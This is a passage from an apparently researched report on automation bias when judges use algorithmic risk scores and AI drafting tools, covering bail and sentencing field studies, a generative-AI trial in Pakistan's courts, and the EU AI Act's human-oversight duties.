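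This weakens but does not defeat the argument for having judges note a provisional decision before they see a recommendation. Participants could abandon their first answer with a click, whereas a judge might have to give reasons for changing it. In another experiment by Green and Chen, on pretrial risk, the most accurate participants were those who made one prediction before seeing the tool's prediction and another afterward. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the AI should give a second opinion after the human, and that a third party should settle any disagreement. That would be expensive for a court with thousands of minor cases.

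None of these participants had legal training, and nobody went to prison because of their answers, which may matter a great deal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The radiologists, however, were experts doing familiar work and still followed wrong suggestions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review reports that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions in real courts.

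### Explanations and citations

An explanation often makes people trust an answer more, though it ought to help them spot mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each and showed them answers from an invented AI system. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

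| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Most draft judgments contain both reasons and citations. Participants who saw both explanations and sources agreed with wrong answers only slightly less often than those who saw neither.

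People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Many participants would have been wrong without AI, so the 78.2 percent does not measure over-reliance. The differences between the rows are more informative.

Contradictions also helped people notice errors. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, but then gave population figures that imply about half. People agreed with the three self-contradictory answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. As models improve, their wrong answers will presumably contain fewer such contradictions, and readers will lose a useful warning.

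Worledge and colleagues relied on this research when they gave their assistant citations, and their results suggest that citations work best when confirming an answer takes less time than finding it. A reviewer can check the date of a last payment in seconds by opening the cited page. A judge cannot check a recommended sentence of ten months this way, because no page in the file contains the right number. Citations also do little to prevent omission errors, because a fact missing from the draft ruling has no citation to check.

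## What judges have done with algorithmic advice in real courts

Most experiments on automation bias put students or online workers in the judge's place. Researchers who study real courts ask how often judges follow a recommendation and whether their departures make decisions better or worse. They can answer the first question from court records, but the second is much harder to answer.

### Why departures are hard to score

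If a judge jails a defendant before trial although a tool recommended release, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, so nobody can tell whether jailing him was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They can't solve it by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have noticed something that the score leaves out.

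In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used records on 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States to estimate how many chose worse than the local algorithm. When they ignored how the court assigns cases and simply assumed the best or the worst about jailed defendants, the estimate ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

The other obstacle is that judges weigh more than risk. A judge who gives a 19-year-old probation despite a high score may accept the prediction and still think prison is wrong for someone so young. If he reoffends, her decision will look like a mistake in the data, although she may have done exactly what she intended. This omitted payoff problem is more serious for sentencing, where punishment and deterrence also count, than for bail, where some laws allow judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will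 miss court or commit another crime.

Randomization can help researchers estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers can give judges the advice in a random half of cases, or use the fact that many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, the low-scoring defendants jailed by a stricter colleague would probably have behaved much as hers did.

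### How often judges follow advice

The best-controlled evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of risk scores with a real judge, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases people on a signed promise to return, and cash bail. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year.

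*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9 percent of cases where the judge had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the advice added less than 6 percentage points. Summaries of the trial tend to report that judges followed the PSA about 70 percent of the time, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as the figure for judges who saw it, but it is the figure for cases where the judge had not seen it.

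Judges also departed from harsh and lenient advice at very different rates, which the average does not show. The table gives the share of cases in which they departed from each. Harsh advice meant cash bail in Dane County and detention in the mid-Atlantic city.

| Court | Departed from lenient advice | Departed from harsh advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, advice not shown | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, advice shown | 11% | 48% |
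| Mid-Atlantic city, advice shown | 12% | 54% |

Judges in both places rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and about one in eight of the lenient ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, the departures put slightly more people in jail than they let out, because the algorithm recommended detention for only about 16 defendants in 100. Judges released roughly 9 of those 16. They jailed roughly 10 of the 84 for whom it recommended release, counting people who did not pay the bail the judge set.

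In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts added a risk score to the sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. Offenders who scored below a cut-off were recommended for diversion from prison or jail. According to *Judging Risk*, a set of studies of Virginia's judges, 46 percent of eligible offenders scored as low-risk in 2016. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received an alternative sentence.

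The recommendation still had an effect. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the advice. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Over the years, however, judges seemed to use the scores less. The tool's influence should have grown if they had become complacent, as operators of reliable machines often do.

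### What a recommendation adds to a score

A recommendation can change judges' decisions even when the score behind it is no more informative than before. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied this effect in bail decisions from Kentucky. Judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began to receive recommendations, but only in cases with scores below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* in the research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Her explanation is that mistakes have less serious consequences for judges who followed advice, because they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

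The same motive can lead to harsher decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards. Misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, hardly changed.

Virginia's guidelines used a separate tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges who wanted to be lenient. In all these cases, the judges may have checked the advice carefully and still let it change their decisions.

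Judges do not extend this leniency equally. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright reported that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts where the tool had most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges there were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

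### Do departures make decisions better?

The optimistic case for algorithms rests largely on a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge and were too lenient with high-risk people arrested for something minor.

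These gains come from simulations that replaced judges with a model no judge was using. Rambachan (2024) narrowed the claim by reanalysing the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better or worse depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

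Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have an algorithm's advice. Their data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more misconduct, but that may reflect her values and not poor judgment. The researchers therefore held the number of releases constant. If a judge released 83 defendants out of 100, they compared those 83 with the 83 who had the lowest risk scores:

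effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm. To estimate the second rate, the researchers needed to know how the defendants the judge jailed would have behaved if released. They inferred this from the cases of colleagues who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

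On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by overriding it at random. The 10 percent who beat the algorithm were as lenient or strict as the others and had similar politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

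Better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they use facts that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. In the court data, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after a hearing about somebody else's arrest for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest gave no information about the person now before them.

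The study's setting may exaggerate how badly judges do in general. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders said little. Judges who departed from the advice therefore had little information that the algorithm lacked. With longer hearings and better evidence, they might have had more to add.

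### Why the Wisconsin trial came out differently

The Dane County results appear to contradict this. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors when the judge saw the PSA, and the PSA's own recommendations did worse than the judge's decisions.

The first result depends on a neat piece of arithmetic that avoids the selective labels problem. An error is either a signature bond for somebody who goes on to commit a crime, or cash bail for somebody who would not have. The second kind is invisible. But because the case numbers split the cases at random, the share of people who would offend on a signature bond should be the same with and without the PSA. That unknown share cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, which leaves

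change in error rate = 2 × (change in share released on signature bond who then offend) + (change in share given cash bail)

In the data that Imai and colleagues published, 22.4 percent of cases without the PSA ended in a signature bond and a new crime, compared with 21.3 percent of cases with it. The share given cash bail rose from 25.2 to 25.6 percent. Together, these figures imply that the error rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise of 0.8 points. A rough estimate from the raw counts puts the margin of error at about 7 points either way, so chance could easily explain both changes, and the trial can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The same judge also decided the cases in both groups, and may have learned how the PSA works and applied that knowledge in cases without a printout.

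The PSA alone recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Many of the additional people the PSA would have required to post bail would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad unnecessary bail must be, relative to misconduct, for the judge's decisions to be better than the PSA's. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge is better even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Below those ratios, the data do not show which is better.

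Angelova and colleagues compare how well judges and an algorithm rank defendants when both release the same number, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as the county set them, including how many people should face cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still give advice that is too harsh, because officials choose the score at which it recommends bail instead of release. A judge who corrects for a badly chosen threshold is useful even if she is no better than the tool at telling defendants apart.

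Virginia's sentencing tool did not measurably reduce reoffending or the number of people in prison, partly because judges continued to be lenient with young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, but it is also a traditional reason for mercy. With the tool, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. If judges had always followed its advice, the increase would have been 15 points. In the 2024 published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the judges' departures were mistakes depends on whether sentencing should aim mainly to prevent crime, which cannot be settled with data.

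### Advice that was simply wrong

None of these studies shows what judges do when a recommendation is plainly incorrect. The closest thing to a field test is an older study of Maryland's advisory sentencing guidelines (Bushway, Owens and Piehl 2012). People worked out the recommended sentences by hand on worksheets, and about one worksheet in ten contained an arithmetic error, so some judges saw a recommendation that was too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the case.

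If judges had ignored the recommended sentence and looked only at the offence, errors in the recommendation would have made no difference. In drug cases, sentences moved with the errors, but only by about half as much as the usual relationship between recommendations and sentences would predict. In violent cases, judges followed recommendations that were mistakenly low more readily than those that were mistakenly high. The researchers found no effect in property cases, perhaps because judges see so many thefts that they have a firm sense of the usual sentence.

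This is good evidence of anchoring by real judges with real defendants. Later laboratory experiments have also found anchoring among professional judges, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because a person had done the calculations. The result for property crimes is the most useful for courts that introduce software. It suggests that wrong advice does the least harm where judges know the type of case well, and that courts should be most careful with unusual offences and new judges.

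### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Until recently, all the field evidence concerned scores and guidelines. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the first large trial of generative AI in a national court system. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. Its answers cite the passages it found so that judges can open them.

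The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. Of these, 1,197 received the assistant and six lectures on how to use it, including how to check for invented citations. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course but had no access to the assistant.

Training greatly affected how much judges used the tool. Judges who took the targeted course logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with about 10 logins and 25 prompts for those who took only the general course. Support for AI in judicial work rose with either course, but only the targeted course clearly raised the share of judges who called themselves frequent users of generative AI, by about 13 percentage points from 55 percent.

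The main result was that courts decided more cases. Court records exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had received the assistant and the targeted course in spring 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20 percent, judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent more than average.

That number is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved about 32 percent more cases, or about 36 extra a month for a judge who usually decides 115. Yet the trained judges sent only about five prompts a week. Some 20 prompts a month seem unlikely to produce 36 more rulings, unless a single prompt often saved hours of work or the trained judges passed on what they had learned to colleagues. The trial also randomised judges, not districts, and enrolment was voluntary, so a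 district's share of trained judges may partly reflect how keen its judges were. Mehmood and colleagues report that the districts were similar beforehand and that the result holds under a range of statistical checks. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size needs to be confirmed with records of individual judges.

The researchers looked for signs that speed had damaged quality and found none. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent for a typical increase in exposure, which is practically no change. These were appeals within the district courts, and reversals by the High Courts will take years to appear. The appeal rate also measures how often losing parties challenge rulings, which is only loosely related to whether the rulings were right.

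The trial also included a comparison of about 4,000 opinions that judges wrote before and after the course and submitted through it. Length, readability and the number of legal arguments hardly changed. A GPT model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions without being told which was which. It rated the later one better in about 59 percent of pairs from judges with the assistant and targeted training, compared with 42 percent in the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. However, a language model may favor prose that another language model has polished, and judges chose which opinions to submit.

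The chat logs provide the figures most relevant to a right to depart. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the result and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the assistant to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from the judge. The answers to this last group are recommendations, and if the share was the same among judges with targeted training, each of them requested about 40 recommendations.

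Nobody knows how good the 40 answers were or what the judges did with them. The trial did not record whether judges accepted wrong advice, so it offers no evidence for or against over-reliance. A judge who adopted a flawed legal analysis, wrote it up clearly and heard no complaint from the losing party would count as a success on every measure in the study.

### Have judges relied on advice too much?

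Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite how often judges reject risk scores and the declining use of Virginia's tool, and think this should reassure legal scholars. Some, such as Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), writing on public administration, warn that automation bias threatens human control of decisions.

The review is right that judges do not approve scores without thinking, because a judge who rejects half of all advice to impose cash bail is clearly making decisions. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail, and tested whether seeing this advice made the judge worse at recognising people who didn't need it. They found no significant difference.

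But judges who often reject recommendations may still rely on them too much. They could reject half of the harsh ones and still make some mistakes that they would have avoided without the advice. The Maryland study found judges following mistaken recommendations, and the Kentucky study found that a recommendation changes decisions even when it gives the judge no new information. The Dane County trial had a wide margin of error, so its results are consistent with moderate harm or moderate benefit.

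Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also acknowledge that the good field studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. They cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which together showed modest falls in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The evidence suggests that judges have not deferred wholesale to risk scores in the courts that have been studied carefully, but smaller effects remain likely.

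### From a score to a draft ruling

Judges who resist a score will not necessarily resist a draft ruling, because rejecting a draft means writing a new one, while ignoring a score adds no work.

Another reason judges resist scores is that the scores leave out factors judges care about. The Virginia judges were lenient with young offenders because the formula counted youth only as a risk factor. A language model can mention the defendant's youth, difficult childhood and new job, and still recommend prison. The judge would then find her usual reasons for departing from the recommendation already addressed, whether or not the model had weighed them properly.

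The judge's sources of information also matter. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's ties to the community, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the defendant's criminal history. This information came from outside the PSA and could contradict it. If the same program drafts the ruling and summarises the file, any fact it misses will be missing from both, and the judge may have nothing to compare them with.

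A draft has some advantages over a score. Its reasons and citations give a careful reader something to check, whereas a score of 5 can only be accepted or rejected. In the Los Angeles experiment, law students who used an AI assistant on default judgments rejected most of its wrong recommendations. Training can also change how judges use a chatbot. In Pakistan, the targeted course led judges to use it more for summaries and improving their own text, and less for open legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

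Better software could make judges rely on its advice more or less. Ben-Michael and colleagues had Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, decide the Dane County cases from the same facts as the PSA, and it was much harsher than the judge. Judges would probably soon learn to distrust such a tool. But models have improved greatly since then, and a judge who has found a program right in 200 drafts has less reason to read the next one closely. The fall in Virginia judges' use of a crude formula is therefore weak evidence of how judges would use a good program. Measuring that would require a trial that follows judges for months, with some known errors in the drafts. A court could hardly plant errors in drafts of real rulings, but it could plant them in practice files, or have a second judge decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft.

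### The accuracy case for limiting departures

If 90 percent of judges make worse decisions than the algorithm when they override it, there is an obvious case for letting them override it less. The case is strongest for bail in places where the law gives judges a single aim, because a departure that raises misconduct without releasing more people seems to benefit nobody there. Angelova and colleagues write that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied.

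It might also spare some people unnecessary jail. Judges there jailed about 10 in every 100 defendants against the algorithm's advice, and these departures were no better on average than the lenient ones. Discretion also allows a judge to jail somebody for having an address in another state, though its defenders tend to imagine a judge who sees the person behind the score.

Always following the advice would also harm some defendants, because it would jail the 9 or so in 100 whom judges now release despite a recommendation to detain. The study's figures imply that about 30 percent of these defendants missed court or were arrested again, a far higher rate than among low-risk defendants. The other 70 percent did neither, but under a binding rule they would have waited for trial in jail.

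Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, but their figures for each judge are generally too imprecise to identify which ones. The data therefore can't support the ideal policy of restricting only the 90 percent who do worse. If a court ranked its judges on such figures, the ranking would partly reflect luck, and judges who feared a low rank would start following advice they believed was wrong.

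There are also reasons to protect a power that people mostly use badly. In many legal systems most appeals fail, but few people would abolish them for that reason, because appeals exist to correct the first court's mistakes. A faulty link to a criminal-records database might give one defendant in 500 somebody else's convictions. This would barely affect the average accuracy of a binding rule, but a judge who can reject the score would be that defendant's only protection. The right to depart matters most in unusual cases like this, which have little effect on averages of how well judges use their discretion.

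Departures also let courts find out whether the algorithm works. If judges jailed everyone the algorithm recommended detaining, courts would never see how those people behave on release. If it exaggerated the risk of homeless defendants, for example, the error would persist because the people it wrongly flagged would never be released. Angelova and colleagues could evaluate the algorithm only because some judges had released people against its advice. A court could get the same information by releasing a few high-risk defendants at random, but it would have trouble defending that to the public.

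These arguments support the judge's power to depart, but they don't show that she should use it as often as judges do now. They also support lenient departures better than harsh ones. When a judge jails a defendant against advice, the court can't learn whether the tool was wrong to recommend release, and the state already has to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. A legislature could let judges release anyone against advice, but detain against advice only on specific evidence, such as a threat to a witness. This would have prevented many of the 10 departures in 100 that put people in jail, but judges would sometimes have to release a dangerous person because they suspected the danger without having specific evidence of it.

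Teaching judges seems more promising than prohibiting the remaining departures. The better judges in the study paid attention to things others could learn to look for, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. In sentencing, judges pursue several lawful aims at once, so even a perfect prediction of reoffending would inform only part of the decision, and accuracy is a weaker reason to limit departures.

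## Duties of human oversight in court

In the mid-Atlantic bail study, most judges who overrode the algorithm made worse decisions than it did. The power to reject a recommendation is of little use to a judge who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. European Union law will soon address this by requiring human oversight. Makers will have to design certain systems so that a person can understand, question and override the output, and courts will have to assign people who can do so.

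### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets human oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8 covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that list as covering tools that help with either task, even if they never recommend an outcome. A supplier cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring a judge to approve every output. Similarly, the SCHUFA judgment treated a credit score as a decision even though the lender had the final say.

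Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A judge who puts a legal question to a general chatbot, as the judge in Cartagena did, is therefore probably not using a high-risk system. But a court that officially adopts a chatbot to answer legal questions can take on the maker's duties under Article 25.

There is also an exception for minor tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the provision, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one further condition. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them,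 never qualifies. The maker decides whether the exception applies, but must document its reasons and register the system.

The Commission has published examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and in *Law Enforcement*, its list for criminal matters.

| What the tool does | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or parts of them | High-risk |
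| Drafts payment orders or small-claims decisions | High-risk, no exception |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk, no exception |
| Scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for a criminal court | High-risk under point 6, no exception |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Covered, but exempt |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it leaves out | Covered, but exempt |
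| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered |
| Transcribes hearings or anonymises rulings | Not covered |

Frankfurt's Frauke, which extracts data from air passengers' claims and suggests text blocks, closely resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples. A program that only extracted the data could be exempt because that task is preparatory. A supplier cannot obtain this exemption by splitting Frauke into modules, because the Commission assesses the combined system.

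The chronology is the most doubtful case. Judge Rodriguez's timelines would fall outside the rules because they organise the evidence without evaluating it. But a timeline that omits a payment can mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary, and the Commission would probably treat a summary as high-risk if it picked out the relevant legal points. The Commission classifies tools by their purpose rather than by the harm an error could cause, so it excludes transcription even though it accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights.

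The Act also covers only AI, and its definition of AI excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. The oversight duties may therefore not apply to Estonia's automatic payment orders, although the Commission would apply them to an AI system that drafted the same orders.

Recital 61 in the preamble to the EU AI Act says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include automated judgments. The case for a ban must therefore rest on other law, such as Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

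The guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the general part of the same package, acknowledge that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Separate guidance on the duties of makers and users is still to come.

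### A deadline in 2027 and another in 2030

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late.

The Act generally applies to a system already on the market before the December 2027 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that buys a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. The supplier could keep selling the same model to other courts in the meantime.

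A weaker duty already applies under Article 4, which requires makers and users of AI to support the AI literacy of their staff. The July amendment softened this duty, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the article no longer requires each person to have a sufficient level of literacy.

### Article 14, step by step

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the maker. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A judge signing 40 drafts in an afternoon is arguably foreseeable misuse, and if so, the maker of a drafting tool has to plan for it.

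Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The maker can build a measure into the software, such as a link from each finding to the page that supports it, or specify one for the court to carry out, such as a daily limit on drafts per judge.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

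- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but the duty it creates is modest. The maker must help people stay aware of the bias, but does not have to show that they make fewer mistakes as a result. A maker might claim to have complied by putting a warning on the login screen. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on makers, because this does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

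Article 14 requires the software to let a judge disregard or reverse its output. This is a requirement for the product and does not give the judge a right to depart from the output. Article 14 does not stop a court president from asking why she rejected a draft, or from setting a caseload that leaves her no time to reject one. CEPEJ's guidelines are stronger on the first point, but they are only soft law.

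Paragraph 5 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face-recognition camera, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act does not require a second person to check a draft judgment.

The court's own duties are in other articles. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a "deployer", the organisation that uses a system. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

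| Duty | Who owes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Maker | 14(1) |
| Build in oversight measures or specify them for the court | Maker | 14(3) |
| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Maker | 14(4)(b) |
| Make it possible to disregard or reverse an output | Maker | 14(4)(d) |
| Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Court | 26(2) |
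| Monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Court | 26(5) and (6) |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Court | 27 |

Article 26(2) is difficult to apply to courts. An employer can replace an incompetent overseer, but a court administration generally can't take a case away from a judge because she lacks the skill to check software. It can only offer her training and support. The article does not mention time for oversight, though a court could reasonably count it as part of the "necessary support".

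### The overseer who takes the blame

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, argues against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and avoid responsibility for it.

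In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. That person can take the blame and so protect the technology, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand, which they seldom had to do at that altitude.

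Judges are easy to put in this position because their names are on the rulings. CEPEJ's guidelines and the Chinese opinions of 2022 both hold judges responsible for their rulings even when they used AI. An appeal court can reverse the judge, but the software supplier is not a party to the case. Elish's description fits best where the judge could not realistically have found the error, for example with only six minutes to review each draft. A judge who had all day to review a draft and never looked up a precedent that did not exist deserves the criticism.

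Defenders of oversight reply that how well people can check software depends on conditions that designers and courts control. Some evidence supports this. Inexperienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions they saw, while law students with a checklist and clickable citations rejected most of theirs. Abolishing the oversight duty would also leave the software in the courts and give the parties even less protection.

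Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit the plan to democratic review. The Act requires less. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, the assessment under Article 27 must describe the oversight measures, which a court could do without testing whether its judges catch errors. Testing the measures on practice files would be a small addition, and until courts do it, the defenders' reply remains unproven for most court tools.

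### What helps people check

The experiments give only qualified support for having judges decide before they see AI advice, because many people gave way once they saw wrong advice. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel gives a judge's reason for the same order. A chatbot tends to argue for whatever conclusion the question implies, so a judge who consults it before reviewing the record may stop thinking too early.

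If a judge enters her provisional ruling and asks an AI program whether it is right, the answer will lean towards yes, so the program should produce its recommendation without seeing her ruling. Another option is the tool in the Commission's examples that only lists facts the judge's finished draft leaves out. It proposes no outcome, so the judge has less to defer to, and its supplier is exempt from the high-risk duties. Nobody seems to have tested such a tool on judges.

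The best evidence from a real court task supports citations that a reviewer can check against the file, but these help only people who open them. CEPEJ recommends that software automatically check each legal citation against official sources and raise an alert if it finds no match, so that the check does not depend on anyone's diligence. This should catch nearly every invented precedent, but not a real precedent that the draft misdescribes.

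CEPEJ's advice against designing systems to persuade is harder to follow because CEPEJ also wants outputs to come with an explanation, and explanations can make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. A designer could try showing the best argument for each side, or a range of possible sentences instead of one number. It is unclear whether this helps, but a supplier can find out by testing each version of the screen with some deliberately wrong outputs, then drop any feature that mainly increases agreement with them.

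CEPEJ asks for judges to be trained to take a critical, "even dissenting" attitude to the software, to know where it tends to fail, and to keep consulting the original sources. Warnings and encouragement to verify helped in the flight simulations, but the trial in Pakistan did not measure whether trained judges caught more errors. Schlegel advises judges to start with questions they can already answer, so that they see the tool's mistakes for themselves. If the Maryland worksheet errors are a guide, experience with the type of case may protect judges more than any course about AI.

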